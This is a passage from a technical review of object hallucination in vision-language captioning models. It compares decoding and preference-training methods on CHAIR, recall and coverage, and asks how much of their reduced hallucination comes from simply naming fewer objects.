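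A fair test compares a new method with greedy decoding, or with beam search using the same number of beams if the method uses several. If the method includes a cutoff, researchers should also test the cutoff alone. They can check whether the method's own calculation matters by replacing its adjustments with random ones of the same size. Tests that use sampling need several runs, because scores can differ by a point or two by chance.

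Greedy decoding also needs less computation. It runs the model once per token, while VCD and ICD run it twice and SID repeats part of the calculation. In tests by Bendre and colleagues, replacing sampling with greedy decoding lowered CHAIRs by 4 to 8 points, and the rough comparison on AMBER shows no loss of coverage. The other methods have to improve on that result to justify their extra computation.

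## How much of a lower hallucination rate comes from saying less?

Naming fewer objects explains much, and often most, of the drop in hallucination in experiments that can separate this effect from more accurate description. To measure its contribution, researchers have to compare systems that describe the same share of the image, and comparing captions of equal length is a poor substitute.

### Invented objects come late

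*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recorded where vision-language models named real and invented objects in captions of 300 MSCOCO images. As a caption went on, the models named fewer real objects and more invented ones. Both became rarer in roughly the last tenth of the caption, where the models tend to sum up the mood of the scene instead.

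Zheng (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, argues that a model relies more and more on its own earlier text to keep a long response coherent and complete, so length itself may not be the cause of the hallucinations. An experiment by Peng and colleagues fits this explanation. When they removed invented objects from the second sentence only, the later sentences contained fewer invented objects and more real ones.

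The same model hallucinates less when it has a tighter length limit. Alvi and colleagues let LLaVA-NeXT write up to 64, 128 and 512 tokens. CHAIRs, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, rose from 11 to 19 to 30 percent. That could happen simply because longer captions mention more objects. But CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, also rose, from 4.6 to 6.1 to 7.5 percent, so the additional mentions were less accurate. *Hal-Eval* (2024) also found that every model it tested hallucinated more in long responses.

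Comparisons between models are less clear. Rohrbach and colleagues saw no obvious link in 2018 between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), LLaVA's captions were almost twice as long as mPLUG-Owl's, yet its CHAIRi was lower, at 10.5 against 14.8 percent. These results are compatible with the findings above because models also differ in how well they recognise objects, so a better model can write more and still make fewer errors per mention.

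### Methods that shorten captions

A method can shorten captions without being designed to. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) looked for the attention heads in LLaVA-1.5 whose attention to the image drops most around invented objects. They switched off candidate heads one at a time, measured how the probability of the invented words changed, and selected 32 of the model's 1,024 heads.

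They then trained only these 32 heads further, teaching the model to prefer human MSCOCO captions to its own captions that mentioned invented objects. During decoding, they also lowered the scores of object words whenever less than 8 percent of the heads' attention went to the image. The results are for 400 images.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
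| Unchanged | 37.0 | 15.6 | 61.1 |
| Penalty only | 31.0 | 14.1 | 62.1 |
| Training only | 26.5 | 10.4 | 27.6 |
| Both | 23.0 | 9.6 | 29.6 |

With both changes, recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The training shortened the captions, probably because the human captions it used as good examples are only about ten words long. The penalty barely changed caption length, but its effect on CHAIRi was small enough to be due to chance.

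In a separate test on 200 images, the same training left CHAIRs at 40 percent when applied to 32 random heads, but lowered it to 10 percent when applied to the selected heads. The choice of heads therefore matters, but possibly because the selected heads affect how much the model says. Sandhu and colleagues accept that this test does not prove the model uses the image better.

Another method, VTI, adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal state while it writes. In tests by Alvi and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5, VTI lowered CHAIRs from 53 to 36 percent and shortened captions from 96 to 78 words, but CHAIRi rose slightly, from 15.3 to 15.6 percent. The captions contained fewer errors because they mentioned fewer objects. On LLaVA-NeXT, however, VTI lowered CHAIRi from 7.5 to 6.1 percent.

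In *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how VTI shortens captions. They gave the model the same text with and without VTI, and at each step compared the score of the end-of-sequence token with the highest score of any other token. VTI narrowed the gap throughout the caption, so the model was closer to stopping at every step. A similar method, Nullu, did not shorten captions but made the model use rare words more often.

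In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) showed that a model trained to stop earlier hallucinates less. Peng and colleagues report AMBER results for a method named "EOS", apparently the same one. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR from 8.4 to 6.4 percent and the share of answers with an invented object from 35.5 to 27.4 percent. They give no coverage figures, so it is unknown how much detail the answers lost.

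### Six methods on three models

Fazli and colleagues tested whether such losses are typical by running six methods on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP and measuring hallucination and recall on 500 MSCOCO images. VCD and M3ID are contrastive methods, AGLA and CAAC change how the model uses parts of the image, and CEI and AFTER edit its internal state. Each cell gives CHAIRs, then recall, in percent.

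| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 46.6 / 79.6 | 33.0 / 64.7 | 50.8 / 75.7 |
| VCD | 53.8 / 80.0 | 42.6 / 69.9 | 59.2 / 74.8 |
| M3ID | 56.2 / 82.2 | 40.8 / 65.2 | 69.8 / 74.0 |
| AGLA | 55.2 / 78.2 | 29.6 / 59.4 | 51.0 / 72.4 |
| CAAC | 38.2 / 74.4 | 30.0 / 64.8 | 38.6 / 72.8 |
| CEI | 31.0 / 68.6 | 30.6 / 64.5 | 30.4 / 69.2 |
| AFTER | 39.6 / 76.5 | 25.8 / 62.9 | 30.6 / 69.4 |

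CHAIRs was lower than with greedy decoding in ten of the 18 cases, and recall was also lower in nine of those ten. Fazli and colleagues call this pattern *risk suppression*, meaning that a method reduces false claims by making fewer claims. They report a correlation of 0.73 between CHAIRs and recall for LLaVA-NeXT. The correlations calculated from the same table for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP are 0.90 and 0.79. Each correlation is based on only seven points, but CHAIRs and recall tend to fall together in all three models.

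Some methods reduced hallucination with little or no loss of coverage. On LLaVA-NeXT, CAAC and CEI reduced CHAIRs by about three points and kept recall within 0.2 points of greedy decoding. On AMBER, AFTER raised LLaVA-1.5's coverage from 48.7 to 51.4 percent and slightly lowered the share of answers with an invented object, from 31.3 to 30.3 percent. However, VCD and M3ID made InstructBLIP worse on both measures.

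The comparison is somewhat uneven. Fazli and colleagues developed CAAC and CEI and chose CEI's settings for each model, but they ran other methods with default settings on models those methods' developers had not tried. AGLA's official code also uses random sampling on some models, which may explain part of its high CHAIRs score on LLaVA-1.5.

The models also answered 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMStar, a test of perception and reasoning. A method that helped a model use the image better should at least not lower its score. No method raised the overall score on more than one of the three models. Most changes were small, and with only 250 questions in each category, a change of a few points could be chance. The results therefore give no sign that the methods improve vision, and only weak evidence that they harm it.

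### Controlling for length

The simplest control is to give every system the same maximum number of tokens. Sandhu and colleagues did this with limits of 64, 80 and 128 tokens. CHAIRs was 23 percent lower with their full method than with the unchanged model at 64 tokens, and 58 percent lower at 128 tokens. They conclude that truncation alone does not explain the reduction.

But a limit shortens only the captions that would have exceeded it. At 64 tokens, the unchanged model wrote 49.5 words on average and the full method 27.9. Rows from different limits make a closer match in length:

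| Version and limit | Average length (words) | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 128 tokens | 84.2 | 51.3 | 17.9 |
| Unchanged, 64 tokens | 49.5 | 28.0 | 10.7 |
| Full method, 128 tokens | 43.7 | 21.5 | 9.2 |

Limiting the unchanged model to 64 tokens achieves 78 percent of the full method's reduction in CHAIRs and 83 percent of its reduction in CHAIRi. Sandhu and colleagues did not report recall at these limits, so it is unclear which of the two shorter versions describes more of the image.

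A second way to control for length is to divide the number of invented objects by the amount of text. In *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that corrects the model's internal state when it changes abruptly between layers or between words. The method reduced mentions of invented objects from 1.12 to 0.58 per 100 tokens. The researchers take this as evidence that the improvement is not simply due to shorter output.

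The figures support that conclusion, but they don't rule out a loss of detail. Recall fell from 80.6 to 72.0 percent, and average length fell from 99.7 to 88.9. A hallucination rate per 100 tokens doesn't measure this loss, because a model can fill the space with remarks about the atmosphere or with more about objects it has already named.

LeHaCE, a 2024 evaluation method, uses several prompts and a regression to compare models at the same description length. This equalises length more fully than a token limit does, but two captions of the same length can still name very different numbers of objects.

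### One greedy run gives every stopping point

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, a November 2026 study by Hansang Lee, compares a modified model with the original at the same recall, meaning that both name the same share of the real objects. To match recall, it makes the original model stop earlier by adjusting a bias on the end-of-sequence (EOS) token.

With greedy decoding, a single run of the original model gives its caption for every positive bias. At each step, the program records the probability of the end-of-sequence token and that of the likeliest other token. The caption ends at the first step where

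log p(end) + bias ≥ log p(likeliest other token)

The bias needed to stop at a given step is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first. In an invented example, a model describes a photograph that has no dog in it: "A man holds an umbrella. He is sitting on a bench. A dog lies next to him."

| Possible stopping point | p(end) | p(likeliest other token) | Bias needed |
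|---|---|---|---|
| After the first sentence | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| After the second sentence | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| After the third sentence | 0.90 | 0.05 | none |

If stopping mid-sentence needs a bias above 8, a bias of 0.5 leaves the caption unchanged. A bias of 1 ends it after the bench, which removes the invented dog. A bias of 3 ends it after the umbrella, which also removes the real bench.

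The shortcut works because the bias changes only the end-of-sequence token's score. Until that score is the highest, the decoder picks the same words as it would without the bias, so the model receives the same text and makes the same predictions. Lee checked this by generating captions for 16 images directly at five biases, and every caption matched the one cut from the original run. With sampling or beam search, each bias would need a separate run.

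Cutting the stored captions at many biases gives a *stopping curve*, which shows the hallucination rate at each level of recall. Lee could also run a model with a bias of −10, which makes it write longer captions, and then recover the captions for every bias between −10 and the ordinary setting.

### Preference-trained models at equal recall

Lee used this curve to examine **preference-trained models**. Their developers collect pairs of answers and train the model to make the better answer in each pair more probable than the worse one. All four models in the study are versions of LLaVA-1.5, and they differ mainly in where the pairs came from. RLAIF-V used feedback from other AI models, CHAIR-DPO used CHAIR scores, and CSR had the model rate its own answers with help from an image-text matching model. HA-DPO used answers with deliberately inserted hallucinations as the worse answers.

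| Model | CHAIRi (%) | Recall (%) | Average length (words) | Object categories per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14.4 | 80.5 | 90 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 93 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 78 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 75 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 84 | 2.8 |

All four produce captions with fewer invented objects but also fewer real ones. With each object counted once per caption, none had a significantly higher F1 score than the original model, because the gain in precision roughly cancelled the loss in recall.

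The *stopping share* is the part of a model's improvement that the original model can match by stopping earlier. RLAIF-V lowered CHAIRi by 11.0 points. When the original model stopped early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall, its CHAIRi was still 4.3 points higher, so early stopping reproduced 6.7 of the 11.0 points, or 61 percent. Lee chose the bias on half of the images and made the comparison on the other half, to avoid fitting the bias to chance features of the images.

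The next table gives stopping shares for two separate sets of 500 MSCOCO images and for AMBER. The fourth column shows the share of the improvement that early stopping reproduced when Lee matched word count instead of recall.

| Model | First set (%) | Second set (%) | AMBER (%) | First set, equal length (%) | CHAIRi gain left at equal recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 61 | 58 | 20 | 0 | 4.3 and 5.0 |
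| CHAIR-DPO | 77 | 61 | 64 | 14 | 2.4 and 4.6 |
| CSR | 86 | 74 | 103 | 22 | 1.3 and 2.5 |

On the MSCOCO images, early stopping reproduced 58 to 86 percent of the improvement. On AMBER the range was much wider. RLAIF-V lost less than two points of coverage there, so matching its coverage required little early stopping of the original model. CSR did no better than the early-stopped original. HA-DPO's improvement was too small to estimate reliably what share early stopping reproduced, but at equal recall HA-DPO had no measurable advantage over the early-stopped original on any of the three sets. At equal length, early stopping reproduced 24 percent of HA-DPO's improvement.

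These shares show how much of the same result a far simpler change could have achieved. They do not show that preference training works by making a model stop early. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the original model's.

A rough comparison with Lee's stopping curve suggests that neither AFTER nor CEI, which Fazli and colleagues tested, does better than ending the caption sooner. Both studies used LLaVA-1.5, the same prompt, a limit of 512 tokens and 500 MSCOCO images, though not the same images. For the unmodified model, Fazli and colleagues measured a CHAIRi of 14.8 percent and a recall of 79.6 percent, close to Lee's figures. AFTER reached a CHAIRi of 10.5 percent at 76.5 percent recall, and early stopping reached 10.6 percent at 76.4 percent recall. CEI reached 9.5 percent at 68.6 percent recall, while early stopping had a lower CHAIRi of 7.7 percent at a similar recall of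 67.9 percent.

Lee tested visual contrastive decoding on the same images. Adding it to greedy decoding left the original model's recall at 80.5 percent and raised CHAIRi from 14.4 to 15.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding it to RLAIF-V raised CHAIRi from 3.4 to 5.1 percent, which was clearly worse than stopping RLAIF-V early.

### Why length and coverage come apart

A caption can be long and still name few objects, because much of its text is about things already mentioned. In Lee's MSCOCO captions, 57 to 65 percent of object mentions repeated a category already named in the same caption. RLAIF-V's captions were about as long as the original model's but named a third fewer kinds of object.

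In Fazli and colleagues' results, too, recall does not always rise or fall with caption length. With AFTER, LLaVA-NeXT's captions grew from 173 to 216 tokens while recall fell from 64.7 to 62.9 percent. With CEI, the captions shrank to 140 tokens with almost no change in recall.

Matching length therefore compares RLAIF-V with an original model that has hardly stopped early at all and still names many more objects. Matching recall compares it with much shorter captions:

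| Model at equal recall | Words, trained / early stopping | Object mentions | CHAIRi (%) | CHAIRs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93 / 52 | 5.5 / 4.6 | 3.4 / 7.7 | 14.8 / 22.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 / 48 | 5.9 / 4.2 | 3.9 / 6.3 | 14.0 / 18.6 |
| CSR | 75 / 49 | 6.2 / 4.3 | 5.5 / 6.8 | 21.0 / 20.0 |

Repeating a real object lowers CHAIRi, so differences in the number of mentions affect the score. Multiplying mentions by CHAIRi gives the number of invented mentions. RLAIF-V makes about 19 per 100 captions, against 35 for the early-stopped original, so it does hallucinate less. CSR makes more invented mentions than the early-stopped original in its comparison, about 34 against 29, so its lower CHAIRi at equal recall comes from mentioning real objects more often.

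If preference-trained models lost recall only because they stopped too soon, longer captions would restore it. Lee tested this by making the end-of-sequence token less likely, up to the point where 5 percent of captions reached the 512-token limit.

| Model | Average length (words) | Lost recall recovered, MSCOCO / AMBER (%) | Added mentions that named a new category |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93 → 98 | 2 / 17 | 6 of 93 |
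| CHAIR-DPO | 78 → 117 | 9 / 24 | 38 of 989 |
| CSR | 75 → 90 | 4 / 8 | 19 of 529 |

CHAIR-DPO's captions grew by half, but about 96 percent of the added object mentions were of objects already named. In one example, RLAIF-V's caption had already named a cake and the people with it, and the extra sentence said that the bride and groom were enjoying their cake. HA-DPO recovered 58 percent of its much smaller loss on MSCOCO. For the other three models, training had changed which objects the captions include, and ending the captions later could not undo that.

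### Adding the lost objects back

For the three models with large losses, the original model's caption of the same image included 47 or 48 percent of the real categories that the trained model had missed. Lee's repair starts with the trained model's caption and looks for objects that appear only in the original model's caption. If the original model gave such an object enough probability at its first mention, the repair adds a sentence of the form "There is also a handbag in the image."

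Lee used the first set of images to choose the required probability at which the repaired captions had the same recall as the original model's, then tested the repair on the second set. The hallucination rate here counts each kind of object once per caption.

| Model | Recall, before → after (%) | Hallucination rate, before → after (%) | Added objects that were real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 66.4 → 79.2 | 8.4 → 21.6 | 45 |
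| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6 → 79.5 | 7.6 → 25.0 | 41 |
| CSR | 64.7 → 79.7 | 12.2 → 25.8 | 45 |
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 80.1 | 26.9 | – |

The repair recovers nearly all the lost recall, but more than half of the objects it adds are not in the image. For RLAIF-V, it added about 199 real objects and 245 hallucinated ones across 500 images. The final hallucination rate is below the original model's only because the trained models' own captions contain so few errors. For CHAIR-DPO and CSR, the repair removes most of the benefit of training.

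Accuracy is poor partly because recovering this much recall requires a low probability threshold, between 18 and 28 percent for these three models, measured on the first token of the object's name. In one failure, the original model hallucinated a parking lot with cars and a fire hydrant, and the repair added the cars and hydrant along with a truck that was actually in the image.

Restoring only half of the lost recall, with thresholds of 56 to 61 percent, worked better than restoring all of it. The hallucination rate was then 5.4 points lower than with early stopping at the same recall for RLAIF-V, and 4.4 points lower for CHAIR-DPO. CSR's 1.9-point difference could be chance. With all of the lost recall restored, only RLAIF-V kept a clear advantage, of 3.1 points.

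Confidence helped to choose which objects to add. It separated real candidates from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.68–0.69, about the same as in other tests of LLaVA-1.5. When Lee gave the model a different image, the AUROC fell to 0.52–0.54, so the confidence score depends on the image.

The same score worked badly for choosing which objects to delete from the original model's captions. Lee removed the objects with the lowest confidence until recall was halfway between the original and trained models. The hallucination rate was then 4 to 5 points higher than with early stopping at the same recall. For this model, an object's position in the caption is a better guide to what to remove than the model's confidence.

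### The gain that remains

At equal recall, RLAIF-V keeps an advantage of 4 to 5 CHAIRi points, the largest of the four. To look for signs that this comes from better use of the image, Lee gave each model the original model's captions and measured how much training had lowered the log probability of the real and invented objects in them. For RLAIF-V, the drop was 4.2 larger for invented objects than for real ones. With the wrong image, the difference was only 0.9, so most of it depended on what the image showed.

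CHAIR-DPO lowered invented objects by 0.5 more than real ones, and this difference was the same when the model was given the wrong image. The model may have learned which objects are often wrong in captions without getting better at checking them against the picture. The image had no positive effect for CSR or HA-DPO either.

The original model can also do better than the stopping curve. When Lee asked it to describe the image briefly, it wrote 74 words with a recall of 79.0 percent and a CHAIRi of 11.5 percent, compared with 13.2 percent for early stopping at the same recall. That difference could be due to chance, but a similar one on AMBER was statistically clear. Some of the advantage that remains at equal recall might therefore disappear if the original model were given a better prompt.

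Lee included only models that had lost recall, which excluded a fifth preference-trained model, POVID. Its recall was slightly higher than the original model's, at 81.4 percent, and its CHAIRi was slightly lower, at 13.7 percent, but its CHAIRs rose from 47 to 58 percent. Two other models are missing because Lee could not confirm that they ran correctly in the test program.

All of these models derive from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model. Lee measured the stopping curves with greedy decoding and a single prompt for detailed captions. Qwen3-VL's captions are more than three times as long as LLaVA-1.5's, so stopping early could have a different effect on them, but the study does not test this.

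## Can decoding remove invented objects and keep the detail?

Ending captions early and penalising uncertain words remove real objects along with invented ones, because a word's position and the model's confidence are only rough signs of what is in the picture. Telling real objects from invented ones requires better evidence, which recent methods get from a second model that examines the image, from attention patterns inside the captioning model, or from training on labelled images. Several of these methods reduce hallucination with little loss of detail, though results vary between models and some methods need much more computation.

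### Scoring each sentence against the image

The reward-guided decoder of Mañas and colleagues, introduced earlier, chooses each sentence of a caption from 30 sampled candidates. A *reward model*, a network trained to score text, supplies a precision score, and an object detector supplies an estimate of recall. The decoder keeps the candidate with the highest combined score:

score = w × precision score + (1 − w) × recall score

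Suppose one candidate caption names only obvious objects and scores 0.9 for precision and 0.5 for recall. Another adds an umbrella and a dog that may not be in the image, and scores 0.5 for precision and 0.8 for recall. If precision has a weight w of 0.5 and recall has a weight of 1 − w, the first caption scores higher overall, 0.70 to 0.65. If w is 0.25, the second scores higher, 0.725 to 0.60.

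Both scorers process the image separately from the captioning model, so they can catch errors that model is confident about, but they also make mistakes. For the precision scorer, Mañas and colleagues trained PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, on pairs of answers in which one had more hallucinations than the other. It scored the better answer higher in 82 percent of new pairs. The detector found only 56 percent of the objects in MSCOCO images, and 63 percent of its detections were correct.

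| Decoding of LLaVA-1.5 | MSCOCO CHAIRi (%) | MSCOCO recall (%) | AMBER CHAIR (%) | AMBER coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 15.1 | 81.3 | 7.6 | 49.3 |
| Beam of 30 | 15.7 | 81.6 | 11.2 | 46.1 |
| Guided, w = 0 | 24.2 | 85.2 | 14.8 | 64.3 |
| Guided, w = 0.25 | 7.7 | 81.6 | 6.5 | 63.8 |
| Guided, w = 0.5 | 5.3 | 78.6 | 4.4 | 60.8 |
| Guided, w = 0.75 | 4.8 | 76.8 | 3.2 | 56.7 |
| Guided, w = 1 | 4.5 | 76.0 | 3.4 | 52.4 |

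With equal weights, CHAIRi on MSCOCO fell from 15.05 to 5.34 percent, while recall fell from 81.3 to 78.6 percent. At a similar recall of 79.0 percent, early stopping in Lee's experiment left LLaVA-1.5 with a much higher CHAIRi of 13.2 percent. The two studies used different image samples, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. On AMBER, every guided setting except w = 0 had both a lower CHAIR and higher coverage than greedy decoding. The method therefore improves the trade-off between avoiding invented objects and keeping detail, and the weight sets the balance between the two.

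A wide search does not by itself remove invented objects while keeping the detail. Beam search with a width of 30 had a higher hallucination rate than greedy decoding on both benchmarks.

The best weight depends on the images, so a developer would have to tune it for each kind. A weight of 0.25 was enough to preserve recall on MSCOCO, while on AMBER coverage stayed higher than with greedy decoding even at a weight of 1. Mañas and colleagues attribute this to the detector, which found an average of 21.4 objects per image on MSCOCO and 9.9 on AMBER. Naming one more detected object raises the estimated recall by about 5 points on MSCOCO and 10 on AMBER, so the same weight produces a different trade-off.

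One of the paper's examples is a photograph of an otter and two frisbees. Greedy decoding produced a caption that misidentified the otter as a brown bear. With a weight of 1, the caption correctly identified a black otter but described the frisbees only as "two circular objects". With a weight of 0, it identified both the otter and the frisbees but invented a small boat.

### The quality of the scorers

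*CLIP-guided decoding*, an earlier method from *Seeing is Believing* (2024), chooses between candidates with SigLIP, a general-purpose model that measures how well text matches an image. When Mañas and colleagues ran its code on LLaVA-1.5, it reached a CHAIRi of 9.5 percent at 80.1 percent recall. This is better than greedy decoding but worse than their own decoder with a weight of 0.25.

At a weight of 1, replacing the decoder's trained precision scorer with SigLIP raised CHAIRi from 4.5 to 7.2 percent and lowered recall from 76.0 to 73.7 percent. The trained scorer did better on both measures, as the threshold model predicts for better information.

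Replacing the object detector with DETR raised recall on MSCOCO to 82.0 percent and left CHAIRi almost unchanged at 5.4 percent. With DETR, hallucination was much lower than with greedy decoding, and recall was slightly higher. On AMBER, however, coverage fell from 60.8 to 53.5 percent. DETR is usually trained on MSCOCO's object labels, which may explain why it helped more there.

Adding 83,000 pairs of answers from another dataset to the scorer's training data made the results worse, raising CHAIRi from 5.3 to 7.8 percent and lowering recall by about a point.

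The guided decoder also improved the trade-off for newer captioning models, but by a smaller amount. With equal weights, CHAIRi fell from 5.8 to 4.8 percent for Llama-3.2-Vision, while recall stayed at 71.5 percent. For the much smaller SmolVLM-2, CHAIRi fell from 6.1 to 5.0 percent and recall from 70.2 to 69.9 percent. Coverage on AMBER rose by 3 to 4 points for both. These models already made far fewer errors than LLaVA-1.5, but they also named fewer of the objects in MSCOCO images.

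### Checking each object as the model names it

*Verifier-guided decoding*, the method of Yang and colleagues described earlier, corrects single objects instead of choosing between sentences. It goes back and rewrites a mention when a small classifier rates it too risky. The method did not help LLaVA-1.5 when the classifier used only confidence signals, but the full classifier uses better evidence.

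The full classifier uses the three confidence signals and two numbers from each of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 attention heads. These numbers are the share of the head's attention on the image and the share on the marker at the start of the text. The marker has no meaning, and many heads direct attention to it when little else is relevant.

Invented objects raised the attention on the marker in 455 heads and lowered it in 569. Averaging over all heads cancels these changes, so the average had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. The classifier reached 0.935. It is a *logistic regression*, which gives each head its own positive or negative weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Yang and colleagues trained it on about 4,000 object mentions that the CHAIR program had labelled as real or invented.

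The method uses evidence already inside the captioning model, without looking at the image again. The next-word probabilities reflected this evidence poorly, and the labelled examples supply the information needed to extract it.

The mild setting uses a threshold that kept 90 percent of real mentions on separate calibration images. The strict setting kept 70 percent.

| Model and setting | MSCOCO CHAIRi (%) | AMBER CHAIR (%) | AMBER coverage (%) | AMBER answers with an invented object (%) |
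|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, unmodified | 15.4 | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, mild | 9.7 | 4.4 | 50.8 | 19.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, strict | 4.6 | 2.8 | 38.2 | 8.2 |
| Shikra, unmodified | 16.5 | 11.4 | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| Shikra, mild | 6.8 | 4.3 | 47.4 | 17.6 |
| Shikra, strict | 4.1 | 3.4 | 37.3 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2-VL, unmodified | 8.6 | 7.4 | 68.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, mild | 4.7 | 1.9 | 55.6 | 10.2 |
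| Qwen2-VL, strict | 3.2 | 1.8 | 40.4 | 6.5 |

On LLaVA-1.5, the mild setting improved the trade-off itself, cutting AMBER's CHAIR by 44 percent while leaving coverage almost unchanged. Going from mild to strict mostly traded coverage for less hallucination, reducing hallucination by another 1.6 points and coverage by 12.6 points.

Even the mild setting reduced Qwen2-VL's coverage, from 68.4 to 55.6 percent. It also cut the hallucination rate by about three quarters, which some readers may consider worth the lost coverage. But Yang and colleagues did not compare this result with an early-stopped Qwen2-VL, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a simpler method could match. The strict setting was a poor trade-off for this model, because it reduced coverage by another 15 points and lowered CHAIR by only 0.1 points.

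Caption length would not have revealed these losses. Qwen2-VL's captions on MSCOCO averaged 86 or 87 words at all three settings. Yang and colleagues give no recall figures for MSCOCO, so only the AMBER results show how much detail each model kept.

A more precise classifier preserved more detail. One version used the same signals as the final one but kept small weights on many heads. Removing most of these weights in the final version raised AUROC from 0.892 to 0.935 and coverage from 47.0 to 50.8 percent, and lowered CHAIR from 4.7 to 4.4 percent.

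The verifier looks less exceptional next to the contrastive method SID, which in the same comparison reached a CHAIR of 5.4 percent and a coverage of 52.6 percent on LLaVA-1.5, better than greedy decoding on both. The verifier's gentlest setting, which kept 98 percent of real mentions, had about the same coverage but a CHAIR of 7.5 percent. SID did less well in the test by Chen and colleagues, where its CHAIR was 8.0 percent at similar coverage. It is unclear why the studies differ, so the size of the verifier's advantage over SID is uncertain.

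### The cost in CIDEr

Yang and colleagues also tested short captions, averaging about 12 words, on 4,500 NoCaps images. CIDEr is usable for captions this short, so the experiment gives a more recent counterpart to the 2021 curves.

They used a different check for invented objects, based on the images' labels from Open Images, a large dataset in which people confirmed that certain objects were present or absent. The error rate in the table is the share of mentioned object classes that were absent, counting only classes that people had checked for that image. Coverage is low because the captions are short.

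| Method | CIDEr | Absent objects (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified LLaVA-1.5 | 103.9 | 6.3 | 20.0 |
| Verifier, mild | 101.6 | 5.6 | 19.8 |
| Verifier, strict | 86.4 | 3.9 | 15.5 |
| SID | 91.6 | 6.4 | 19.6 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 69.0 | 7.3 | 19.0 |

The mild setting reduced the error rate by 0.7 points, a small but statistically clear improvement, and lowered CIDEr by 2.2 points. Moving to the strict setting reduced the error rate by another 1.7 points but lowered CIDEr by another 15.3. The loss therefore rose from about 3 CIDEr points per point of error removed to about 9. Better evidence allows the first corrections with little loss of caption quality, but the trade-off returns as the threshold becomes stricter.

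The mild setting reduced errors by only 11 percent on NoCaps, compared with a 37 percent reduction in CHAIRi on MSCOCO. Short captions contain fewer doubtful objects near the end for the verifier to remove. The classifier was also trained on MSCOCO labels, so it may work less well on the less familiar objects in NoCaps.

### Greedy decoding and sampling in the same table

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) has a very low score of 69.0, but the comparison is probably not like for like. The unmodified model and the verifier both used greedy decoding, while Yang and colleagues ran each competing method with its own decoder. Researchers often run VCD with random sampling. Chen and colleagues, for example, sampled from the whole vocabulary at a temperature of 1. Sampling alone can lower CIDEr and add invented objects.

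*Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024), which introduced SID, shows that the measured benefit of contrastive methods depends on the baseline. On POPE's yes-or-no questions, these methods clearly beat ordinary sampling. With greedy decoding, they beat the unmodified model on questions about objects that often appear together but did slightly worse on questions about random objects.

Bendre and colleagues found that VCD's plausibility cutoff undoes only part of the harm from sampling. The contrast may also account for part of the loss, since Yin and colleagues found lower NoCaps scores for VCD even under greedy decoding. Yang and colleagues do not report results for ordinary sampling on the same 4,500 images, which would show how much of the loss comes from the contrast. The 35-point gap therefore does not measure the effect of the contrast alone. The comparison between the unmodified model and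 the two verifier settings does not have this problem.

### Finding facts separately

*Differentiated beam decoding* is meant to improve captions without a detector, a reward model or any training. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* that details in a long caption go wrong partly because the model relies on what it has already written. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 wrote that a scene contained several people and then predicted that there were five. When the researchers hid the earlier sentence, it predicted four.

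Their decoder therefore finds individual facts before it writes the caption:

1. It asks the model for a random fact about the image and searches for several different answers in parallel. An ordinary beam search would tend to keep near-copies of one answer, so this one adds a bonus for differing from the answers already chosen.
2. It selects up to ten facts that are both probable and different from one another.
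3. It gives these facts and the image back to the model, which combines them into one description.

The bonus is low when the model's internal representations of the words in two partial answers are similar, so the search favours, for example, one fact about a man and another about the plant behind him. The same model generates every fact, but it starts each one without the others as context.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 500 Visual Genome images with their own measures, based on CLIP. This model turns images and sentences into lists of numbers that can be compared. *CLIP-Recall* measures how well the caption's sentences, taken together, represent the labelled regions of the image, and *CLIP-Precision* measures how well the regions represent the sentences. Each cell gives CLIP-Recall, then CLIP-Precision, using the five closest matches.

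| Model | Greedy | Beam search | Differentiated beam decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.07 / 28.78 | 26.18 / 28.82 | 26.48 / 28.87 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25.86 / 28.07 | 26.02 / 28.22 | 26.07 / 28.43 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.20 / 26.26 | 25.77 / 26.65 | 27.08 / 26.10 |

The new method had the highest recall on all three models and the highest precision on two. But most of the differences are only a few tenths of a point, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Neither measure counts objects, so we can't tell how many invented ones the decoder removed. The method may improve the trade-off slightly, but this experiment is too weak to establish that.

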